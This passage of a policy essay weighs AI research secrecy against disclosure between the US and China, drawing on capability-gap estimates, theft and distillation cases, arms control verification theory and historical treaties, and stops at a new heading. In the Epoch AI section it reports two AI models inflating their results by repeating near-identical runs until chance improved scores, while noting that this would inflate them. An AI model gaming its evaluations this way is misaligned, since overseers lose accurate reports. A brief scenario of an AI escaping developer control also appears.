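Export controls on encryption failed more slowly. In the early 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez took eight days to find one by trying possible keys. Strong encryption had already spread abroad through PGP, a free program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. MIT Press printed its source code as a book, which the controls did not cover, so people overseas could scan the pages. The US government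 lifted most of the controls in January 2000.

The controls delayed strong encryption in ordinary products but did much less to stop governments and experts, who could get it elsewhere. They also did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak "export" encryption of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

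### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most careful recent estimate of the American lead comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American institute that tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. In May 2026 it judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best public American models.

CAISI used a statistical method designed for school exams. The method assumes that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>). CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests in five fields, including hacking, software engineering and mathematics. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which a 200-point advantage triples the odds of solving a task.

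DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks on which DeepSeek had an even chance. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 looked roughly equal to American models only two months old. CAISI's figure is more convincing because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some non-public ones, which are harder to train for. DeepSeek made a more modest claim in its technical report, putting V4 about three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

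The gap looks much smaller in comparisons of percentage scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, as reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper.

These percentages depend heavily on how many easy tests go into the average. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96% on one mathematics contest. On a test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%.

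The gap has been especially large in hacking, one of the abilities that worry governments most. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American study, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). But that gap can also close within months. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. They caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

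The latest reports differ on how far Chinese models trail American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a proprietary American model within 93 days on one index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but remained 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on another. Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The China scholar Samm Sacks called the gap "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

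All these estimates compare models that outsiders can use. The real American lead may be longer, because US laboratories keep their strongest models to themselves for months. Chinese companies may also have better models than they have released, but they have fewer chips to train them on.

The chip shortage also makes it difficult to tell how much of the lead comes from secrecy. Ahmed attributes China's difficulties to export controls on chips and a crackdown on copying. EconoTimes reports that Z.ai's next model, expected in November, may not appear until 2027 because of American limits on computing power. If chips account for most of the gap, publishing more research would reduce the American lead less than advocates of secrecy fear. But a stolen algorithm would be especially valuable to a company short of chips, which could use it to train a better model on the hardware it has.

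### Theft, hiring and copying

The publicly documented thefts are serious but give little sign that China's progress depends on them. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose arrest Aschenbrenner cited, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files mainly described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres, so they would have helped a rival more with building computing capacity than with training a particular model.

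A breach at OpenAI came closer to exposing algorithmic insights. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal discussion forum in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the company believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. A state could presumably have done the same and been harder to detect.

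These cases cannot show how much theft has gone unnoticed. RAND's experts said most of the state attacks they knew of never became public. A Chinese laboratory that stole a training method could also claim to have discovered it, and outsiders would have trouble disproving this.

People also carry knowledge across borders legally. In December 2025 Tencent announced that Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, would be its chief AI scientist. But China does not depend on such recruits. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found that more than half of the DeepSeek researchers whose careers they could trace had studied and worked only in China, where American security clearance rules could not have applied to them.

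Copying from public products is much better documented. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

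Anthropic has a commercial interest in the issue and supports stricter export controls. Its figures also don't show how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models. But the speed of MiniMax's response suggests that distillation can pass on some of a new model's abilities soon after release. Classifying the underlying research would not prevent this, since the copier needs only the model's answers. Companies can close suspicious accounts, hide their models' reasoning or delay releases. Delaying releases is the most effective of these measures and costs the most revenue.

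### Independent discovery in AI

Laboratories can quickly reproduce a secret method, as they did with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. It said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning but withheld the details and hid the model's full reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published its method. Moonshot described a similar method at the same time.

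OpenAI's secrecy held for about four months after it released o1, until R1 appeared. It had lasted longer before the release, as Reuters had reported on an early version of the project in November 2023, 14 months before R1. The release showed rivals that the approach worked and let them measure how well. They may also have trained on some of the answers from OpenAI's models, so the case does not cleanly separate imitation from independent discovery.

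In a newer example, from cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI say in the joint statement that they "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models. They say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Anyone with the necessary ability could therefore find them too, and the companies add that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

The statement does not show that the two companies found the same weaknesses. Even if they did, they have models of similar strength, hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so their experience suggests only that equally capable laboratories will make similar discoveries at about the same time. A laboratory whose models are six months behind might need at least another six months to make the same discoveries.

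The announcement may shorten that time, because Chinese researchers now know the search is worthwhile, as Soviet physicists did after Hiroshima. The warning was still sensible, because defenders could not have moved to safer systems without it.

The NSA's request to pause this research makes sense if the main danger is that China will steal the results, but it does not slow a Chinese laboratory doing the work itself. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources, in the story carried by Geo News, said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If both figures are right, the pause has used up almost two-thirds of the American lead in this field.

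A test by the research group Epoch AI suggests that strong AI models do not make all rediscovery easy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models to invent a training technique as good as self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had recently published. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models had seen the SDPO paper.

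Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, without internet access, and told them to improve on a strong existing method. The models had to propose ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

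Both models also exaggerated their success by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they wrote in their records that this would inflate the results. A government that used such models to reproduce a rival's secret would need skilled people to check everything the models reported.

Knowing about a technique was not enough to reproduce it either. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised details of the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. A stolen document may therefore be less useful than Aschenbrenner supposes if the thief lacks people who can make the method work, in which case protecting experienced staff might matter more than protecting papers.

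The test covers one technique and only AI models working alone. Human researchers seem to have found the idea more easily, since another team, led by Siyan Zhao, published a closely related form of self-distillation in the same month as SDPO. China has many capable researchers who can use AI as an assistant. Epoch's result is good evidence that AI models can't yet rediscover secret techniques on their own, but weak evidence that rival laboratories can't. Owen and Bye also expect later models to do better.

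### What a few months are worth

The value of a delay depends on what a country does with it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027. If they discovered the weaknesses around October 2026 and Chinese laboratories are three to nine months behind, China could find similar ones between January and July 2027. Preventing theft could give the companies enough time to protect themselves, though many banks, hospitals and government agencies will take longer.

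A lead of a few months is less useful for making AI safe than a longer one. The six-month safety pause that Aschenbrenner suggested would leave the United States two months ahead if its lead is eight months, but three months behind if its lead is three. A government would need a fairly accurate estimate of its lead before risking a pause, and current estimates differ too much to provide one.

The military argument needs an even longer lead, unless AI progress becomes much faster. None of the public estimates of the lead is close to the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive. But the recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss makes it harder to dismiss his suggestion that months might be enough.

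In CAISI's comparison, American models gained roughly 460 points in eight months. At that pace, two extra months would add about 115 points, raising a model's chance of solving a given task from 50% to about 65%. That is a useful advantage in a competition between hackers, but much smaller than the gap between the two armies in the Gulf War.

Better secrecy produces a one-time gain in a country's lead, which slower research then gradually erodes. Suppose China is eight months behind and moving at the same speed as the United States. New security rules stop enough theft to put China ten months behind, but slow American research by 10%. The United States then loses a tenth of a month of its lead every month. After 20 months the lead is back to eight months, and it continues to shrink. If the rules slow research by 20%, the gain disappears in ten months.

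This calculation assumes that China can keep up its pace through its own research. If Chinese laboratories mostly copy American discoveries, slower American progress will slow them too, and the lead will last longer. DeepSeek's quick reproduction of reasoning models and its largely Chinese-trained staff suggest that they can do much of this research themselves, but the mass copying of Claude's answers suggests that they still find American models useful.

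Secrecy is therefore easiest to justify for particular discoveries that would do great harm before defenders could respond, and for model weights, which a rival can use as soon as it steals them. The gain from restricting ordinary research would last several years only if the restrictions slowed American laboratories by no more than a few per cent. A 5% slowdown would erase the two-month gain in the example in just over three years.

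## Whether disclosure reassures a rival or exposes the discloser

A country that gains only a few months by restricting ordinary research may lose little of its lead by disclosing more. But a rival can use what it learns to sabotage a project, attack a data centre or decide how fast it has to move. Governments that negotiated over warships, missiles and biological weapons faced the same problem. Their disclosures rarely ended hostility, but a few low-risk ones helped rivals avoid misreading each other.

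### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to let rivals inspect everything because inspectors looking for banned weapons also see things that would help the inspectors' side in a war. Arms races are usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat on any agreement to stop. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by allowing full inspection.

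In their model, one state can secretly build arms, and its rival can respond by arming too or by attacking, which harms both. The first state chooses whether to allow monitoring. If it does, the rival is more likely to catch it cheating but may also learn how to fight it more effectively.

Suppose the first state stays closed, so that its rival has only spies and satellites. A deal is then possible only if

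*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A round of secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success is worth *W* to the cheater, compared with *V* if the deal collapses. The left side is what cheating puts at risk. *S* is the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war. The cheater can lose its share of *S* if its effort succeeds, because everyone soon knows about the new arms, or if its effort fails and the rival detects the attempt, which happens with probability *τ*. The factor *δ*, which is less than 1, discounts future gains.

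Inspections must raise *τ* enough to deter cheating, without revealing so much that the rival would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call these the transparency requirement and the security requirement. If intelligence alone can catch cheating, states can limit arms without inspections. If inspections are necessary but would reveal little else, states can still agree. If the necessary inspections would reveal too much, no level of openness satisfies both requirements, and the arms race continues.

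Without the trade-off between reassuring a rival and exposing oneself, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because enough inspectors could make detection certain and both sides would save the cost of the race.

The model also suggests that a refusal to open up is weak evidence of bad intentions. Coe and Vaynman explain in their online appendix that a state without a deal stays closed to protect its advantages in a conflict, since its rival already expects it to arm. China might therefore keep Americans out of a data centre even if nothing alarming was happening inside.

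Coe and Vaynman assume, for simplicity, that the monitoring state sometimes misses cheating but never sees cheating that isn't there. They accept that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because an honest state might be punished anyway. This matters for AI because false alarms are likely, as the inflated public estimates of Claude's training compute suggest.

### An illustration with invented numbers

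Suppose a state gains *G* if it cheats on an agreement undetected and loses *P* if its rival catches it. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating is worth (1 − *d*)*G* − *dP* on average, so it has no expected benefit when *d* is at least *G*/(*G* + *P*). With *G* = 3 and *P* = 2, the rival needs at least a 60% chance of catching a cheat to remove the incentive.

Suppose also that mutual restraint is worth 1.5 to each side, and that every monitoring measure reduces security because of what it reveals.

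| Measure | Chance of detection | Security cost | Value of restraint minus cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief written declarations | 30% | 0.5 | 1.0 | Too weak, because cheating still pays |
| Inspectors who see everything at a site | 70% | 2.0 | −0.5 | Too costly, because the state is better off without a deal |
| Inspectors who see only the relevant equipment | 70% | 0.8 | 0.7 | Works |

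A weak measure can be enough if the rival has other sources. If satellites and spies catch 45% of cheats, and declarations independently catch 30%, the combined chance of detection is 1 − (0.7 × 0.55), or about 62%. That is just above the required 60%, and declarations expose the discloser less than either kind of inspection.

The required chance of detection also depends on whether anyone punishes cheats. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, published a paper arguing that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. For example, the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but did not leave the treaty until 2019. If a slow response cuts *P* from 2 to 1, the required chance of detection rises to 75%, and none of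 the three measures is good enough on its own.

### Iraq, warships and missiles

Iraq is the clearest case of a government that feared inspections for reasons other than hidden weapons. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, it obstructed them mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office. That office had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes, so inspectors needed to investigate it, but it also protected Saddam from assassination.

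Saddam's fear was reasonable. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior US officials nevertheless took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war. This claim is harder to establish, because US leaders had wanted to overthrow Saddam for years.

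The Iraqi case also weakens the common proposal that a neutral body inspect both sides and report only whether they are complying. Such inspections would remove the trade-off in principle, but each state would have to believe that its rival cannot infiltrate the inspectors.

Iran accepted close monitoring of its civilian nuclear plants in 2015 but much less access to its military bases. Coe and Vaynman thought this was sensible, because inspections of the bases could have helped the United States choose targets. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that international inspectors had visited for years. Iranian officials accused the inspectors' agency of helping the attackers, and Iran suspended cooperation with it. There is no public proof that the attackers used inspection data to choose targets, and foreign intelligence services had long known about the main sites.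 But other governments are likely to remember the attack when they consider accepting inspections.

Before the Second World War, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories and reserve soldiers were much harder to assess without them. Britain opposed inspections because they would have exposed its shortage of military supplies to friends as well as enemies. It feared that if the French saw the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty put it, they might stop relying on Britain's promise to defend them against Germany.

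Disclosure can hurt a state by revealing its weaknesses as well as its strengths. If China declared how few AI chips it had, American officials might be reassured, but they would also learn that their export controls were working.

The INF Treaty of 1987 is the best example of negotiators reducing the security risk of disclosure. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed giving inspectors access to one production plant, where a sensor could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were mainly trying to hide waste and incompetence. These changes made a deal possible, but better inspections were probably not the only reason for it, because Gorbachev was also trying to end the Cold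 War.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three sets of cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off arose in some very expensive contests, but nobody knows how much of that money a solution would have saved.

### Military exercises in Europe

Europe's rules on announcing military exercises are the longest test of whether disclosure builds trust. Governments worried that an enemy could use a large exercise as cover for a surprise attack. They demanded more information in each agreement:

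| Agreement | Notice required for | Time in advance | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | More than 25,000 troops | 21 days | Voluntary |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | Required from 17,000 troops |
| Vienna Document, current version from 2011 | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | Required from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |

The Helsinki measures did little to improve relations. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, reviewed them for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which oversees the current rules. Governments announced 72 large exercises between 1975 and 1986, and foreign observers attended 47 of them. In those years the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and Poland imposed martial law. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced Zapad-81, a huge exercise near Poland, but did not give the troop numbers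 that the Final Act called for.

The Stockholm talks began in January 1984 and made little progress at first. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* credits a meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev with giving them political momentum. The breakthrough came in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated that it would accept inspections on its territory. The final agreement required each government to accept up to three inspections a year, with no right of refusal, and to announce exercises of more than 40,000 troops at least a year ahead.

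Relations between the leaders thus improved before the most useful disclosures took place. Richter likewise concludes that governments could strengthen the early measures only once they had agreed to reduce tensions. But disclosure then helped too, because the first observation visits in 1987 confirmed that both sides were following the rules, and Richter writes that the contacts between officers helped to build trust.

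Every troop threshold for giving notice of exercises also gave governments a reason to stay just below it. The threshold was the last major dispute at Stockholm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, and NATO accepted a higher one than it wanted. Warsaw Pact critics soon accused West Germany of shrinking some exercises to between 10,000 and 12,000 troops to avoid giving notice. Any such reduction may have done some good, because smaller exercises were less useful as cover for an invasion.

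Later evasion of the rules on observers was more worrying. In *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*, Davis reports NATO's complaint that Russia divided large exercises into parts with fewer than 13,000 troops each to avoid having to invite observers. The thresholds had also become too high to cover deployments before smaller wars. A 2010 OSCE article notes that the troop deployments before the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia did not require observers.

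The Vienna Document's transparency measures failed in early 2022. In January Russia refused an inspection that Latvia had requested, reportedly citing Covid-19. On 11 February Ukraine asked Russia to explain the troops near the Ukrainian border, and Russia missed the 48-hour deadline for a reply. A Russian official told TASS, the state news agency, that the movements were regular training and did not require notification. Russia then skipped two meetings on the subject. On 14 February Belarus and Ukraine agreed to observe each other's exercises. Ten days later Russian forces invaded Ukraine, some of them from Belarus.

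The rules could not stop a government that had decided to attack, but they made its behaviour easier to interpret. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they helped Ukraine and NATO countries draw public attention to the build-up. A refusal to cooperate is still ambiguous, since Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had no banned weapons left and Russia refused to answer questions when it was about to invade. Other governments needed separate intelligence to tell the difference.

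After invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing its annual military data. Hernández (2023) reported in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* that Moscow expected its data to reach Ukraine. Sergey Shoigu, then Russia's defence minister, had already said that without trust, verification "becomes a source of intelligence information". The complaint was self-serving, since Russia had started the war, but it was accurate. Troop data that had been fairly harmless in peacetime could help Ukraine choose targets.

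### Missile launches

Governments have found it much easier to keep giving each other advance notice of missile tests. An unexpected launch can look like the start of a nuclear attack, and the country that detects it may have only minutes to respond. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile test, including the planned date, launch area and expected landing area. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. China gave the United States advance notice of a test over the Pacific in September 2024, although no treaty required it to.

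Rival states can keep exchanging such notices even when relations are poor. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty, it said it would continue to send them. The notices reveal little, because the other side's satellites and radars would probably detect the launch anyway, and the same equipment can confirm that a notice was accurate. The sender also benefits, because a notice reduces the risk that another state will retaliate by mistake.

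A warning can reassure a rival only if it reaches the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine, and President Yeltsin reportedly activated the briefcase he would use to order a nuclear strike.

A notice of a large AI training run would look similar on paper, but the recipient would have no radar to confirm it.

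### New START

New START required much more disclosure than the launch agreements. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each to inspect the other up to 18 times a year. By early 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

The inspections continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, until the pandemic interrupted them. Disclosure had clearly not created lasting trust, but it could continue without much. The two militaries had learned to inspect each other under earlier treaties, when relations were improving, and both still wanted the information.

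In August 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russia blocked the return of inspectors under the New START treaty, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation. President Putin said the West had helped Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. The United States responded by withholding its own data. Both governments said they would keep to the main limits, but American officials could no longer certify that Russia was doing so.

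The inspections had not changed, but the war had made them more dangerous for Russia. In the earlier illustration, this would be like the third measure's security cost rising from 0.8 to more than 1.5. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that President Biden extended the treaty for five years in 2021. It expired in February 2026.

A list of data centres disclosed under an AI agreement may seem harmless today but could become a list of targets during a crisis over Taiwan. For this reason, governments may stop disclosing information just when they most need to understand each other.

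### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without a system of inspections. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual declarations about certain laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and in 1991 they added vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. By 1995 only about 70 of the 139 members had ever submitted a declaration, and only 11 had done so every year. In the late 2010s roughly 80 of more than 180 members submitted one each year.

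The most serious violation came from the Soviet Union, which did submit declarations. It greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty in 1972. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. When the annual declarations began in 1987, the government used them to present its work as peaceful.

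The Soviet Union's false declarations did not expose its programme. Western governments learned the programme's true scale mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. The declarations had carried almost no risk of detection, and they gave the Soviet Union something to cite when others became suspicious.

American openness did not reassure Moscow. In December 1991 Soviet experts visited former biological weapons sites in the United States. Ken Alibek, then deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir that the visit convinced him the Americans no longer had an offensive programme. His superiors still wanted a report with the opposite conclusion. A visit can convince inspectors without convincing their government, especially if officials have built careers and budgets on the threat.

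Members spent years negotiating inspections to fix these weaknesses, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would probably not catch a determined cheat but could expose its biological defences and its drug companies' trade secrets.

### What makes a technology hard to control

The biological case is a closer parallel to AI than missiles are, because peaceful and military work can look almost identical. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask why states have managed to limit some technologies with civilian uses but not others. They look at two features:

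- **Distinguishability** is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other.
- **Integration** is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology are more likely to learn about other weapons and products.

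Poor distinguishability means that states need more intrusive inspections. High integration makes those inspections more dangerous. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets after 1970: few obstacles to limits | Warships and combat aircraft: limits checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
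| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern drones, satellites after 1970: no lasting limits on the weapons |

Satellites moved into the bottom-right group, the "dead zone", during the 1970s. Early military satellites looked and behaved differently from scientific ones, but later spacecraft could approach another satellite either to repair it or to destroy it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover even the American Space Shuttle. The United States considered inspections but feared they would expose too much about its other military and civilian satellites, and three rounds of talks failed.

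Nuclear plants are also hard to judge from outside, since the same equipment can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb, but they have few other uses. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal nuclear technology, but they did not expect inspections to reveal much about West Germany's armed forces. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that the country was not building a bomb.

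Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. The difference between a military and a civilian system may be hidden in the code, and a state that revealed the code could expose many other weapons and products. They conclude that efforts to limit AI will face insurmountable problems.

Their evidence supports a less sweeping conclusion. AI is not among the 24 technologies, because their rules leave out technologies that only improve other weapons, so the claim about AI is a prediction from the theory. Biotechnology is an exception within the dead zone, because states did ban its use as a weapon, though without a way to check compliance. The prediction also concerns limits on military AI, whereas a government could announce a training run without proving that the model was civilian.

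### How AI changes the trade-off

A rule that covers every large training run, whatever its purpose, avoids much of the distinguishability problem. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have been easier to check but ruinous for their economies. Requiring notice does far less economic harm than a ban, because companies can go ahead with the run.

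Coe and Vaynman think a civilian company's site is usually safer to inspect than a military base because it holds fewer state secrets. This favours inspecting commercial data centres over those run by armed forces. But a frontier laboratory's most valuable secrets are in the code and data running on its machines, which an inspector might need to check. If the laboratory also works for the military, the same visit could reveal defence secrets.

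The company would also suffer much of the harm from an inspection, while the whole country would benefit. Suppose restraint is worth 1.5 to the United States and an inspection does 0.8 in harm, nearly all of it through trade secrets that OpenAI loses. The deal would benefit the country overall, but OpenAI would have a strong reason to oppose it. Chemical companies had a similar worry about the Chemical Weapons Convention and pressed for limits on inspections. That treaty still passed, so concerns about commercial secrecy don't always prevent an agreement.

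AI models are harder to control than missiles because they can be copied. Inspectors could watch soldiers destroy a missile and know that it was gone, but a laboratory that deleted a banned model in front of them could have another copy elsewhere. An agreement is therefore easier to check during training, when a model needs thousands of chips.

AI projects also leave less time to detect cheating. The battleship treaties worked partly because a country that discovered a violation had years to respond. The cluster in the earlier example could finish a large training run in 29 days, so an annual declaration might arrive after the rival had already trained the model. Monitoring would have to be almost continuous, which would increase both the chance of detection and how much the monitoring revealed.

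*G* could also be higher, perhaps 18 instead of 3, if secretly building superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. With *P* still at 2, the required chance of detection would rise from 60% to 90%. No plausible set of voluntary declarations would make detection that likely. Technical tools for checking a training run without exposing its code might, if developers can make them reliable enough.

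Rival governments that believed an uncontrolled AI could destroy them both might accept inspections that they would refuse for an ordinary weapon, because restraint would be worth a greater risk to their security. But if they disagreed about the danger, the less worried government would find the same inspections too risky.

A disclosure can be useful without deterring cheating. A warning that an AI system has escaped its developer's control is valuable even if the sender hides everything else, as long as the recipient can check it against what it sees on its own networks. Like a missile-launch notice, the warning helps the sender avoid retaliation. The US–China incident channel has better prospects than an exchange of algorithms because it requires less trust and reveals less.

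Exchanging lists of large data centres would be closer to the warship treaties, because each side can check the lists with its own satellites. Rivals could not accurately declare their algorithms without giving away the secret, and a false declaration would be about as hard to detect as the Soviet ones on biology.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states agree on how they will behave instead of what they may possess. For example, the United States and China could promise not to use AI to attack each other's hospitals or power grids. Neither would have to open its laboratories, because the victim could observe an attack, although it might struggle to prove who did it. But a state could respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a computer intrusion, but not for a secret project that gives one country a decisive advantage or produces an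 AI that nobody can control.

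## Whether claims can be checked without revealing the research

An ideal inspection of a rival's AI project would let inspectors answer one agreed question, such as whether a company had trained a model above a compute threshold, and learn nothing else. That would largely remove the trade-off between transparency and security. Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s, because inspectors counting nuclear warheads must first confirm that the warheads are real.

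### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

Suppose Russia agrees to dismantle a thousand warheads. American inspectors must make sure that Russia does not hand over fakes and keep the originals. But any measurement detailed enough to expose a fake would also reveal how a real warhead works.

The traditional solution in warhead inspections is an information barrier, a machine that measures a warhead and shows only a green or red light. The warhead's owner may fear that the machine leaks its measurements, and the inspector may fear that the owner has rigged the light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that these barriers make inspection equipment more complex, so both fears become harder to settle.

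*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers, presents an alternative in which nobody takes the sensitive measurement. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. The 2012 paper illustrates the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and secretly pours an equal, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice and finds that each pair matches, so he can be fairly confident that the tenth does too. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't tell how many marbles came from the bags.

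The warhead method uses neutrons instead of marbles. The inspectors first need a warhead they believe is genuine, perhaps one they picked from a deployed missile. The owner privately measures how many neutrons reach each detector through a genuine warhead, and preloads the detector with the difference between that count and an agreed total. If the total is 1,200 and a genuine warhead would add 700 at a particular detector, the owner preloads 500. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,200, which is what the inspectors would see with nothing in the beam. A fake that added 900 at that detector would bring it to 1,400.

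An owner might try to cheat by preloading detectors to suit a fake, so the inspector randomly chooses which detectors to use on the trusted warhead and which to use on the item under test. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. Cheating also risks revealing something about the design through the pattern that a mismatch leaves.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes rather than real warheads. The equipment confirmed that identical patterns matched without revealing them, and could detect significant differences. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) says that such systems often need specialised hardware and rely on limited, one-time measurements.

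The method works because one genuine warhead can serve as a standard for others of the same type. Training runs have no such standard because each one is different, so an inspector has to check the developer's own account of what its computers did.

### Recomputing part of a training run

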